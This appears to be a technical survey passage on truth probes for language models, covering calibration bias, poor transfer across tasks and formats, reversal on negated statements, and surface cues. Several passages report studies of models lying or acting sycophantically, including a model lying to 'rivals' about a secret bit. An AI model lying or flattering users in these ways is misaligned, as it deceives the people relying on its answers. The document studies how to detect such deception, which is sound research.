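Researchers knew of such biases before probing for truth became common. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify another as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%. The model's answers were biased towards labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt and words that are common in general. When most of the examples were positive but the last was negative, its answer was "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

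The main effect was a shift in all the probabilities together. With one prompt, moving the cutoff for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by replacing the review with "N/A", which should get 50% for each label but got 62% for "Positive". They then rescaled the probabilities so that "N/A" got 50% for each. But on the logic task, this method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy only to 55.9%, because the shift for a meaningless input differed from the shift for real ones.

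A model can also split probability among different wordings of the same answer, leaving less for each. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of asking what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options that include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when the right option was written as "U.S. of A." The paper's correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:", so that an answer isn't ranked lower merely because its wording is rare.

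*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that this competition can't change the answer when the total probability of other wordings is smaller than the top option's lead. If the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the next has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other wordings. Even if all of it belonged to the second option, that option would reach just 0.45. For models trained to follow instructions, competition could have changed the answer on at most 5% of items when the prompt showed the options and two worked examples. Competition is therefore a weak explanation for disagreements in a modern yes/no test that names its permitted answers, and a stronger one for early experiments that didn't name them.

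Models' preferences for answering "Yes" or "No" have lasted longer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) rephrased classification questions about legal texts in several ways. On the 3,394 English items, Llama-3.1-8B answered "No" 1,391 times when asked whether a description was right, and 1,390 times when asked whether it disagreed with that description. "No" to the second question means the description is right, so many of those answers can't reflect a view about the text.

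Models differ in whether they favor Yes or No. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "might". Qwen3-0.6B was right on 94% of questions where the correct answer was Yes and about 10% where it was No. For Granite 3.2 8B, the figures were 29% and 89%. Only nine of the models scored above 50% on both kinds of question.

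The wording of a question can matter as much in stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time on questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that the versions with "not" can sound like a request for agreement. A model that interprets them this way and answers Yes is endorsing the statement, but the researcher records a rejection. A probe that correctly classifies the statement as true will then appear to contradict the model, although the two agree.

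### Free text and sampled answers

The margin is also an imperfect measure of what a model would say. *My Answer is C* (2024) and *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the full replies of models trained to follow instructions. The first paper reports that this token often misrepresents the reply, especially where a model is likely to refuse, and the second that replies change less than the first token when the prompt changes. Forcing a choice can also hide a failure to answer. Hasan and colleagues had to restrict Qwen3-4B to Yes or No because up to 96% of its unrestricted replies did not comply. A probe that disagrees with the margin may therefore disagree with an answer the model would not have written.

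When a model samples its answer, chance adds another source of disagreement. With two permitted words, the probability of YES is

P(YES) = 1/(1 + e^(−m/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. As T approaches zero, the model always gives the more probable word. At T = 1, a margin of 0.85 makes YES 70% likely, so two samples for the same question will differ 42% of the time. A probe whose reading never changes would agree with one of those answers and disagree with the other.

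Asking repeatedly reduces this noise but doesn't remove an offset. In the example with six statements, the false statement with a margin of 2.0 gets a YES in 88% of samples, so a test that credits a model with a belief when five sampled answers agree would credit it with believing that statement 53% of the time. The share of YES answers over many samples is more informative because it still ranks the statements, with 88% for that false statement and 97% for the true one with a margin of 3.4. Researchers who can't see a model's scores can use that share to estimate the margin and check for an offset before they interpret a disagreement.

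## Probes that fail on new kinds of data

Researchers can correct a misplaced threshold by choosing a new one, but this doesn't help when a probe measures the wrong thing on new data. A probe trained on statements about cities has learned only how the model's hidden states differ between true and false statements about cities. In arithmetic or a long conversation, the hidden states may differ in another way, but the probe still scores every item, often with high confidence. If the model answers correctly and the probe gives the opposite label with high confidence, the result looks the same as it would if the model believed something other than its answer.

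### How the angle between truth directions causes errors

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. In task A, true statements cluster around (2, 0) and false ones around (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A well-calibrated probe for this task has w = (4, 0) and b = 0, and is 97.7% accurate. In task B, the clusters are just as far apart, but the line joining their centres is at an angle θ to the line in task A. True statements centre on (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ) and false ones on (−2 cos θ, −2 sin θ).

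The probe ignores the second number, so the distance it can use shrinks from 2 to 2 cos θ. Its accuracy on task B is

accuracy = Φ(2 cos θ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The cosine is 1 when the two truth directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. The last column below counts false statements with readings above 0.9 and true ones with readings below 0.1.

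| Angle | Cosine | Accuracy on B | AUROC on B | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.5% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 6% |
| 75° | 0.26 | 69.8% | 0.768 | 14% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 29% |
| 120° | −0.50 | 15.9% | 0.079 | 67% |

At 90°, the probe's readings are unrelated to truth in task B, yet 58% of them are above 0.9 or below 0.1, and half of those are wrong. A reading is confident whenever the hidden state lies far along the probe's direction, whatever the reason. At 120°, a typical false statement is at (1, −1.73) and gets a reading of 0.98. A model that answered every question in task B correctly would disagree with this probe on 84% of them.

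### Transfer between question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, measured such angles in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of the answer. They then tested each probe on the other six datasets.

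In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. The probes for two of the general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe did on another dataset, explaining about 35% of the variation. Most pairs of sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state, had less than 15% overlap in the numbers they used.

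The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong for these cosines, because a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, and at that angle the probe in the example is still 84% accurate. Even so, when Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, the probes on average recognised only 52% of the model's correct answers and contradicted the other 48%. They also accepted 34% of the wrong answers. A more cautious threshold reduced that to 9%, but then the probes recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

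### New tasks and instructions

A probe trained on one task can fail on another even when both use the same facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built six tasks from facts about which country a city is in. The simplest used statements like "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones stated a count, for example that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

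In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth that the first probe missed. A two-city statement only requires checking two facts, so the model may not have needed to count. The five-city statements were also longer, so counting may not be the only cause of the first probe's failure.

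Probes did not reliably transfer better to data on similar subjects. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on the simpler city statements, but did much worse on two-step sums.

Poulis and colleagues also trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple factual statements, the two kinds of probe were almost orthogonal. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was present. But probes trained with different wordings of the question were closely aligned.

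This is a problem for researchers who train a probe on bare statements but get the model's answer by asking it a question. To compare the probe's output with that answer in the same context, they have to apply the probe to hidden states produced while the model is answering, which is a kind of data the probe wasn't trained on.

### Longer conversations

The format of a conversation can cause the same kind of failure. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short scripted conversations and tested probes on two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on the bare statements transferred well to conversations that ended on the claim, but poorly to those where small talk followed it.

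The researchers always tested on a topic left out of training, so unfamiliar topics can't explain the difference between the formats. They also centred the hidden states separately for each format and topic. This removes any shift that a new threshold could correct, so the remaining difference was a change in direction.

Ending every conversation with a fixed request to check it for lies greatly improved probes' transfer from short conversations to long ones. Ending with a request to count letters also helped, though less. Part of the benefit therefore came from giving every conversation the same ending rather than from directing the model's attention to lies.

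The content of a conversation can also make a probe fail. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on general yes/no questions, then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant made increasingly strange claims about chakras. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe still ranked correct answers to general questions above incorrect ones, but it ranked incorrect answers about chakras above correct ones. A researcher who checked the probe only on general questions, even within that same conversation, would have missed this reversal.

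### Unfamiliar wording

All these experiments tested a probe on a different kind of data from the kind it was trained on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained new probes on each altered version of their data. If a probe trained and tested on misspelled statements does badly, the cause isn't that it learned its direction from unaltered statements.

Researchers altered statements from four datasets with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine translation into French and Spanish, and tested ten models. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on simple true and false statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording and got worse as perplexity rose. Translation reduced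 their accuracy more than its perplexity would predict.

When the test was restricted to exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, the AUROC was higher but still fell at about the same rate as perplexity rose. A model can therefore answer a question correctly while a probe gives a wrong reading on a misspelled version of it. The model's own true/false judgements deteriorated even faster than the probes did. Unusual wording adds errors to both the probe's readings and the model's answers, so they disagree more often.

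Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth is itself fragile. The results are consistent with that, but the probes read only the final token, and information about truth may still have been present at other tokens.

### General and specific truth directions in one model

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that poor transfer between two tasks does not rule out a truth direction that works for both. They studied mainly Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), two new sets of lies and several existing honesty tests. A probe trained on any one of these sets had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out items from the same set.

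Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but they failed on both new sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One set contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A researcher might well suspect a hidden belief in these cases, but an ordinary truth probe does little better than chance on them.

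For the other set, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because those went against the user's instruction. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The labels explain at least some of this result. A probe that learned literal truth from this set would classify true statements as lies, so its AUROC on ordinary statements would be close to 0.

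A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one, about as well as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has general truth directions alongside specific ones. They then removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were accurate on their own kind of data and near chance on the rest, so the model also had information about truth that was specific to each kind.

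They also found a better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, it is

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the numbers in the hidden states vary and how they vary together. This Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Take w₁ = (1, 2) and w₂ = (1, −2), which have an ordinary cosine of −0.6. If the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.01, the second hardly affects either score, and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.92. The two probes look opposed but rank items almost identically.

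The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the probe trained on the test data is nearly perfect on that data, so any probe that correlates strongly with it must also do well. The result still means that low ordinary cosines, like those Azizian and colleagues reported, can exaggerate how different two probes are in practice.

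### A poor probe or no common representation

A probe that works on one task can fail on another for two main reasons. The model may represent truth in the same way in both tasks, while the probe learned something that only works in the first. Or the model may have no common representation of truth for any probe to find. In either case, the failed probe's readings don't support a claim of hidden belief. Better training data can fix the first problem, but the second requires a separate probe for each kind of data.

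Training a new probe on the second task shows whether the information is there. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an extreme example. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish the two.

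On a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in the rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. This second probe had about twice as much training data and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, but its success shows that the information had not disappeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found two probes that were perfect on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. The first score would suggest that the model represents its lies as true, and the second that it represents them as false.

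If a new probe fails too, the test data may contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task where the best possible probe score is known. On a new kind of data, the share of variance that a probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The most that any method could have predicted from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the amount predictable from simple features alone rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 78%, of the range between these two limits on the old data and 82% on the new. The lower score was therefore not evidence that the model's representation had got worse.

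Success after joint training is weaker evidence for a common representation than it seems. In the two-number example with an angle of 90°, the tasks share no truth direction, but a probe that points halfway between the two directions is 92% accurate on both tasks because it is only 45° from each. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so one probe can combine many unrelated directions this way. Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven datasets worked about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than using each separate probe on its own dataset.

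A better test is to train a probe on many kinds of data and then try it on a kind that was left out. Azizian and colleagues' probes did much worse in that test, which is evidence against a single direction that works for every task. But probes transferred well among the five kinds of statement in Ying and colleagues' experiment, so the representations are probably not completely separate either. Most plausibly, related tasks share part of their representation of truth and distant ones share little.

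When Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along various truth directions, most of the specific directions made the model slightly favour correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction made it slightly favour wrong ones. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones and the model uses only the specific ones. But failed transfer doesn't prove that the underlying mechanisms are separate. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their importance for sycophancy and for lying. Across twelve models, the two lists of top heads overlapped by 40% to 87%, even though truth probes transfer poorly to sycophantic answers.

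### What a transfer test should hold out

Many tests of probes change only the topic between the training and test data. *Rift* (2026) collected honest and lying responses about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. *Rift* left transfer to other formats for future work. Azaria and Mitchell's test on a sixth topic also used short statements of the same general kind.

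Success of this sort is weak evidence because the topics usually share everything else. If the sentences follow the same patterns and the researchers produced the false ones in the same way, a probe that has learned some feature of those patterns will transfer to a new topic as well as one that has learned truth. A more demanding test would also hold out:

- wording, by using paraphrases and sentence patterns that don't appear in training;
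- task, for example by training on single facts and testing on counts or arithmetic;
- format, including the instruction, the length of the conversation and the position of the claim within it.

A probe that works on one new dataset may fail on another. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, using labels balanced to remove surface cues. When they compressed Gemma-2-2B's hidden states from 2,304 numbers to 16, a probe kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and on one of the new sets. On the other, PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, it no longer did significantly better than chance.

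Researchers should test a probe on the kind of data where they want to interpret its disagreements with the model's answers. To claim that a model hides its beliefs from users who push back, they need a probe that works on held-out conversations with such users. They should report the probe's accuracy there at the original threshold as well as its AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and can stay high even when the original one misclassifies many of the new examples.

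## Negated statements that reverse the probe

Adding the word "not" to a statement can make a probe fail. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Germany" (false), then applies it to "Paris is not in Germany". When asked, the model correctly says that this is true, but the probe scores it 0.27, which counts as false. The probe may have learned to recognise cities paired with their own countries, which separates true statements from false ones only when they don't contain "not". This is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the model secretly believing that Paris is in Germany.

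### Early tests with negations

Levinstein and Herrmann found this kind of failure in 2023, when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They negated some of the original test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and reversed the labels to match.

A last-layer probe trained on other topics was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts but only 40.8% accurate on their negations. Accuracy on the negations was 37.3% in the two earlier layers tested. If a model judged every negated statement correctly, the last-layer probe would wrongly contradict it on 59% of them.

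The reversal was only partial. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would have failed wherever it had succeeded before, so it would have been right on only about 17% of the negations. The results for statements about companies were less extreme, with accuracy in the last layer falling from 72.2% to 55.5%.

Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on data that included the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts was still only 52.6% in the last layer and 60.1% in the best one. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere. But the negations were a small addition to about 16,000 affirmative statements, and they accept that more examples would probably have produced better probes.

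### Contrast-consistent search and the word "not"

Contrast-Consistent Search, Burns and colleagues' label-free method, seems better suited to negation because one part of its loss pushes the readings for opposite answers, p⁺ and p⁻, to add up to 1. The opposite answers can also be a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The other part of the loss, the confidence loss, pushes the readings away from 0.5.

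Before training, the method averages the hidden states of the plain statements and subtracts that average from each of them. It does the same separately for the negated statements, to hide which statement contains "not". After training, the probability that the plain statement is true is the average of p⁺, the probe's output for the plain statement, and 1 − p⁻, where p⁻ is its output for the negated one. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so the method can't score below 50%.

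When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to their plain and negated statements, the probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the average reading was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although about half of each group were true, so the probe had learned to detect "not". A pair with exactly those readings has a loss of about 0.001, and a probe that tracked truth with the same confidence would have the same loss. Training therefore doesn't favor truth over negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that a probe for any yes/no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss.

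Subtracting each group's average should have made it harder for the probe to detect "not", because in a linear probe it gives the plain and negated groups the same average score before the sigmoid. But Levinstein and Herrmann's reported results come from small neural networks, which can use other differences between the groups, such as how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. Marks and Tegmark later used this method to train linear probes on city statements and their negations. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these probes transferred to other data about as well as probes trained with labels, so the method doesn't always produce a probe that detects "not".

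Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain why the results of contrast-consistent search (CCS) vary so much. They tested CCS on nine datasets with Llama-2-7B, training the probe from 30 different random sets of starting weights. Average accuracy was 99% on city statements but 54% on one set of inference questions. On another dataset, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the probe's starting weights.

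They also found that the confidence loss does more than stop the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Without it, accuracy on city statements fell to 70%, and it was only 67% when they ruled out the 0.5 solution in other ways. The confidence loss favours directions along which the hidden states differ a lot, so the method works best when truth is one of the largest differences within each pair. In a dataset about causes and effects, the largest difference was whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant.

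### Two directions that explain the reversal

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a geometric explanation for the failure on negations. They model the hidden state of a statement as roughly

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The t_P term has opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements with the same truth value. For "Paris is not in Germany", τ is 1 and p is −1, so τ·p is −1. For "Paris is in Germany", τ is −1 and p is 1, so τ·p is also −1. The sign of the t_P term therefore depends on whether the claim would be true without the "not".

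For a worked example, set μ to zero and let t_G and t_P be orthogonal, with squared lengths of 1 and 2. True affirmative statements are at t_G + t_P and false ones at the opposite point, so a probe trained on them has w = t_G + t_P. It gives a true affirmative statement a score of

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 1 + 2 = 3

True negated statements are at t_G − t_P, so the same probe gives them

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 1 − 2 = −1

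The sigmoid turns these scores into readings of 0.95 and 0.27. The second is the reading for "Paris is not in Germany" in the opening example. False negated statements score 1, which gives a reading of 0.73, so the probe ranks every false negated statement above every true one.

The table below covers other lengths of t_P, with the length of t_G fixed at 1. The last column gives the cosine between the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements and the direction that separates true from false negated statements.

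| Squared length of t_P | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 | −0.60 |

The probe reverses on negated statements whenever t_P is longer than t_G. A longer t_P also makes the probe more confident on the affirmative statements it was trained on, so high confidence on affirmative statements does not mean it will classify negated ones correctly.

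*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated truth directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction that combines the two reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether the negated statements were true, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements usually ranked the false ones above the true ones.

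Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which true and false statements of both kinds differed most. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, so a method based on the largest difference could easily pick t_P.

Schouten and Bloem found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2-7B: one for truth, one for the truth of the claim without "not", and one for the presence of "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that the reversing feature may be a close association, such as the one between "Beijing" and "China". Text probability showed a similar reversal in Llama-2-70B, where true city statements tended to be more probable than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), but true negated statements tended to be less probable (−0.63). After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France. A probe that tracked association or probability would look like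 a truth probe on plain statements and reverse on negated ones.

### The model, the probe or the layer

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that failures on negation come more from the model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of that model. In the more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference.

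This is good evidence that the model matters, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass and still misclassify many negated statements. A probe's failure also doesn't show that a model lacks a consistent representation of truth, since Vicidomini's general direction worked on negations in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

Whether a probe reverses on negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

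At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares roughly match the squared lengths in the formula, a probe trained on affirmative statements should reverse on negations at layer 7 and be near chance on them at layer 12. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so the choice of layer may partly explain their mixed result for that model.

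Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negated versions. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. If a probe reads "Paris is not in Germany" as false in an early layer, the model may have retrieved the fact but not yet combined it with "not". In that case, its later, correct answer doesn't contradict a settled belief.

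A model's training can also change how it represents negation. Laubrock trained probes on plain geographic statements in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. On negated statements, the probes usually scored false statements above true ones, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. After the models were trained to imitate example dialogues, new probes trained in the same way reached about 0.69 and 0.98 on negated statements. Copying the dialogue-trained OLMo 2 model's hidden states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 gave the base model 82% of the improvement in answers. The dialogue training therefore changed how the model represented the statement, as well as how it answered.

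Whether a probe disagrees with a model's answers can depend on the statements used to train the probe. The base Apertus model's answer scores also ranked negated statements backwards. A probe trained on plain statements would tend to agree with that reversed ranking, while an accurate probe trained on negated statements would disagree with it. Laubrock did not test whether the answers and the reversed probe were wrong on the same items, but the probe's reversal suggests that the answers depended on whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not".

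### What training on negations fixes

The simplest fix is to train the probe on both affirmative and negated statements. In a balanced set, half of the true statements are at t_G + t_P and half are at t_G − t_P, so their average is t_G, and the average of the false statements is −t_G. A probe based on the difference between these averages uses only t_G. In the worked example, it scores every true statement 1 and every false statement −1.

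When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the training data, the probes improved mainly on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, a topic that was not in the training data.

Adding negated statements only rules out properties whose relation to truth reverses when "not" is added. "Paris is not in Germany" is true, widely believed and easy to check, so adding statements like it can't rule out a probe that tracks common belief or ease of checking instead of truth.

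Researchers can also check a probe for logical consistency without knowing which statements are true. Its readings for a statement and its negation should add up to about 1. In the worked example, the probe trained on affirmative statements gives "Paris is in Germany" 0.05 and "Paris is not in Germany" 0.27. The sum is 0.32, and the probe labels both statements false. At least one of those labels must be wrong, so neither reading is good evidence against the model's answer.

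Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Levinstein and Herrmann's "not" detector passes because its average readings of 0.968 and 0.035 add up to almost exactly 1. It is right about half the time, but finding that out requires labelled statements.

### Statements joined by "and" or "or"

Probes have done better on compound statements. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single city statements transferred well to pairs joined by "and". Bao and colleagues' probes of Llama-3.1-8B ranked statements joined by "and" or "or" better than chance on all six topics, although they did worse with "or" on three of them.

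A probe can have a high AUROC on "and" compounds and on "or" compounds without distinguishing between the two words. Suppose a probe adds 1 for each true part and subtracts 1 for each false part. A two-part compound then scores 2 if both parts are true, 0 if only one is, and −2 if neither is. These scores rank every true compound above every false one for "and", where only compounds scoring 2 are true, and also for "or", where only those scoring −2 are false. But the probe gives 0 to both "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Italy", which is false, and "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Italy", which is true. A stricter test would use the same parts with both words and require a single threshold to classify all the compounds correctly.

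## Surface cues and faulty labels

Even a probe trained on negated statements can score well by using surface cues. Correct answers may be longer or more complete than wrong ones, share more words with the question, or sound more plausible. Hidden states carry information about these features, so a probe can predict correctness without detecting any judgement by the model about what is true.

### A probe that reads only length

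Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them correctly, and its correct answers tend to be longer. A probe learns to tell long answers from short ones and nothing else:

| Answer | Correct | Wrong | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Short | 100 | 400 | 0.2 |

This probe is 80% accurate and perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.80. But if the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the probe gives that short answer a reading of 0.2. If the model then confirms that "Paris" is right, the probe and the model disagree, even though the model may have no doubt about the answer. The same would happen with all 100 short correct answers.

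In some data, however, wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this when it re-evaluated methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Across three question sets, length alone identified wrong answers from Mistral 7B with an average AUROC of 0.69, about the same as a method that analyses hidden states. A probe that had learned elsewhere to treat longer answers as correct would do worse than chance on such data.

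### Visible features against hidden states

The obvious check is to train a second classifier on the visible text and see whether the probe beats it. Villuri and colleagues did this with conclusions that models wrote for logical arguments, using two other language models to judge whether each conclusion was correct. The text classifier used ten features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict labels, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Under lenient labels, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve performance.

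The explanation is that these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visibly incomplete. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment can't show that the hidden states contain information about correctness, not that the information is absent.

Another language model makes an even stronger text baseline. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, which is evidence against Llama having much private information about its own mistakes. Features of the prompt can also predict correctness well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions over these features by at most about three percentage points.

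Probes sometimes outperform text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could tell which capabilities a request calls for when its wording was misleading. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the text baselines. The task concerned capabilities, not truth, but the result shows that hidden states can contain information that simple text classifiers miss.

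### Cues from the task and the prompt

A cue may separate groups of items instead of individual answers. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise documents or turn structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its question answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that labels all data-to-text responses, and no others, as hallucinations has an AUROC of 0.712, slightly above the 0.704 published for Azaria and Mitchell's probe on this dataset.

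The data-to-text prompts are in a recognisable format called JSON, and a linear probe on a related model's hidden states detected that format perfectly. Testing within each task removes the cue:

| Test data | AUROC of a linear probe |
|---|---|
| All three tasks together | 0.795 |
| Question answering | 0.690 |
| Data-to-text | 0.656 |
| Summaries | 0.638 |

Some signal remains within each task, but much less than the combined figure suggests. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the probe to another question-answering dataset, its AUROC fell to 0.51.

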